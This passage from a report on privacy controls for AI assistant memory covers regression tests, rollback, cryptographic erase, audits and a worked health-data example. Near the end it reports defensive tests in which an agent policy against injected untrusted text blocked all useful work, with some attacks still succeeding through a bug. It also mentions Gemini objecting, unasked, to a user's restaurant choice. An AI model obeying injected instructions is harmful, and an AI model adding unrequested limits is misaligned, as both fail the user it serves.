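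Commey's own experiment shows why even changes that look harmless need testing. He added general rules to the prompts of two small models. With one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, answers that met the citation and content rules of a document-search task fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output improved results on a different task, extracting structured data, so a company that tested only that task would have released the change.

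A golden set catches collapses like that one much better than small declines. If an update makes a setting fail in 1% of replies, a set of 200 requests will miss the problem 13% of the time, and a set of 50 will miss it 61% of the time. A company could therefore run the small set after every change and test thousands of requests before replacing a model, mostly on settings that protect someone's health or safety. It should also compare each case before and after the change, because the average can improve while some cases get worse.

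Finding a regression helps only if the company can return to the old version, so it needs to keep an exact copy available, along with the system instructions and memory software that worked with it. Keeping two large models running costs money, but the company could do it for a limited time or only for users whose settings failed the test. If the personalisation is stored in trained weights, the company would also need to keep the old adapter or transfer it, as Heirloom does.

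The company should not roll back users' data at the same time, because an old copy of the memory store would contain facts that users have since deleted.

### Destroying keys to erase backups

Backups, like other old copies, can keep information that a user has deleted. Companies make them hard to change or lose, which also makes it hard to remove the record of one user's allergy from every backup.

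A company can get around this by encrypting each user's records, or each separate memory, with its own key and storing the key outside the backups. Destroying the key makes every copy of the data unreadable at once, including copies on tapes in another building. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) cover this method, called cryptographic erase, in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The new edition expands the kinds of key that organisations may use for it and clarifies when keys managed by an outside party may be acceptable (NIST, 2025). The public draft, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), defines sanitisation as making access infeasible "for a given level of effort", a weaker standard than proof that the data no longer exist.

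The guidance concerns storage media, but an assistant's memory is more scattered. Ameur and colleagues found that destroying the encryption key to a message leaves a summary of it readable if the summary is encrypted under another key. The lists of numbers used for searching by meaning, the error logs and any connected files also need their own keys. Using a separate key for each small piece of data allows more exact deletion but creates more keys to manage, and losing a key destroys data that the user wanted to keep. If a backup also contains the keys, the deleted data can still be recovered. Destroying keys also doesn't remove what a model has learned from training on the text.

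### Outside audits with planted values

Users can't inspect any of these measures, so independent auditors have to. They could open several hundred accounts, plant random codes unique to each along with ordinary facts such as allergies, use the settings as the help pages instruct, and then try to recover what they planted.

To avoid the gaps in earlier audits, the tests should also include accounts that never receive the facts and use separate accounts for each test date. Other accounts should keep their facts, to confirm that the assistant can recall them.

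If auditors tested deletion on 300 accounts and found no failures, they could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of accounts. To claim fewer than 0.1%, they would need 3,000 accounts with no failures, and asking more questions in each account would not reduce that number.

An audit would be much stronger if the provider also let auditors see what entered the model's context for each test reply. They could then detect a forbidden fact even when the model did not mention it. Several providers restrict independent testing in their terms and would first have to permit it.

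### A health-data request from start to finish

Suppose Leila tells her assistant, "Never use my health data outside medical questions." The assistant first has to turn this into a rule that software can apply, such as "exclude entries labelled health unless the purpose is medical". It should show her the rule and the entries it covers, because her request doesn't settle whether suggesting lunch counts as a medical question. If it doesn't, the assistant won't take her food allergy into account and may suggest something she is allergic to.

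One solution is to let Leila approve a separate food preference, "no sesame in recipes", that leaves out her diagnosis. Anyone who saw the preference could still guess the diagnosis, so she should make that choice herself.

The assistant then has to label Leila's data, including indirect remarks such as "no tahini for me, thanks". If a classifier recognises 98% of health remarks and Leila has made ten, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one. A missed remark would remain available in every later chat until someone corrected its label. A page listing all entries with their labels would let Leila do that.

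When Leila starts a new request, the system must classify it as medical or not. A model that gets this right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in 63% of runs of 100 requests. If Leila instead pressed a button to open a medical chat, and health entries were excluded everywhere else, software could apply the rule without interpreting her words.

A summary also has to carry the labels of the messages it draws on. If 5% of her messages concern health and a summary covers four random messages, the chance that it needs a health label is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. For a summary of 100 messages, the chance is over 99%, and the rule would restrict nearly everything the assistant has stored about her. The software should therefore summarise health messages separately from the rest.

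| Step | What software can enforce | What still depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a fact | No entry without an origin, a label and Leila's confirmation | Whether a remark concerns health |
| Starting a request | No health entries in a chat that is not medical | Whether the request is medical, unless Leila uses a button |
| Writing a summary | The label passes to anything made from health entries | Which messages belong in the health group |
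| Sending a message | No tool call that carries a labelled entry to the wrong recipient | Whether a reworded message still reveals the entry |
| Answering | No exact terms on a list, such as the name of a medicine | Whether the answer hints at a condition |
| Reading other data | No access to sources that Leila has excluded | Whether to infer a condition from the rest |

The last row is the hardest to enforce. An assistant with access to Leila's calendar and shopping list might find an appointment at an allergy clinic and an adrenaline pen. Neither entry is labelled as health data, but the model can infer that she has an allergy. The company can instruct the model not to draw such conclusions and test how often it does, but software could rule them out only by excluding the calendar and the list.

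ChatGPT already has such a compartment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes a separate space for health conversations, which the company does not use to train its main models. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces dedicated Health experience for personal wellness support*, Health can use some context from other chats, but other chats cannot access Health files or memories. If the separation works as described, software enforces most of Leila's rule for anything she says in Health.

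A rule that protects only the Health compartment would not cover health remarks made elsewhere. OpenAI says ChatGPT will suggest moving to Health when a user starts a health conversation in an ordinary chat, but ChatGPT has to recognise the topic and the user has to accept. Leila mentioned her allergy while asking for a birthday menu, which might not have prompted the suggestion. Her March chat would then be outside the compartment, and the rule would not cover it.

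### Cost, lost usefulness and legal retention

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that protections on retrieval commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. The measures described here also cost money, some more than others. Filtering entries by label before a search is routine database work. Calling a second model before an outgoing message costs more, but is necessary only when labelled data might leave. Release tests and old models kept on standby cost money at each update, whether or not anyone has set a preference. A company could reasonably begin with permission checks and exact reply checks, which are cheap and don't depend on the model following instructions.

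A more serious objection is that compartments could make an assistant less useful, because many people want it to remember them. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven participants welcomed an assistant that carried information about their disability or body into later chats. One was pleased that it remembered their weight when they discussed doses of medicine. Another participant only wanted somewhere to eat with a friend, but Gemini objected to a restaurant because it didn't fit their diet. A compartment could serve both people if they can choose what information passes in and out of it.

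Very strict rules can make an assistant nearly useless. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, one policy stopped an agent from sending anything after it had read untrusted text. The agents' combined score for seven abilities, which drops to zero if any one of them is lost, was zero in every configuration. The policy also had a bug that kept the email search tool from updating the record that the outgoing check consulted, so with one model, 10% of the attacks still counted as successful in two set-ups. PerMIT kept agents more useful by asking for approval instead of refusing, though that leaves some of the work to the user.

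Finally, a company may have a legal duty to keep data that a user wants erased, as OpenAI did in 2025, and destroying the keys could then break the law. The company can still stop the assistant from using the data by moving the encrypted records to a separate store, giving the only key to its legal staff and removing the key from the assistant's software. The assistant then can't retrieve Leila's allergy, even though the company still has the record. The settings page should tell her that the data are locked but not yet erased, and the company should destroy the key when the duty ends.
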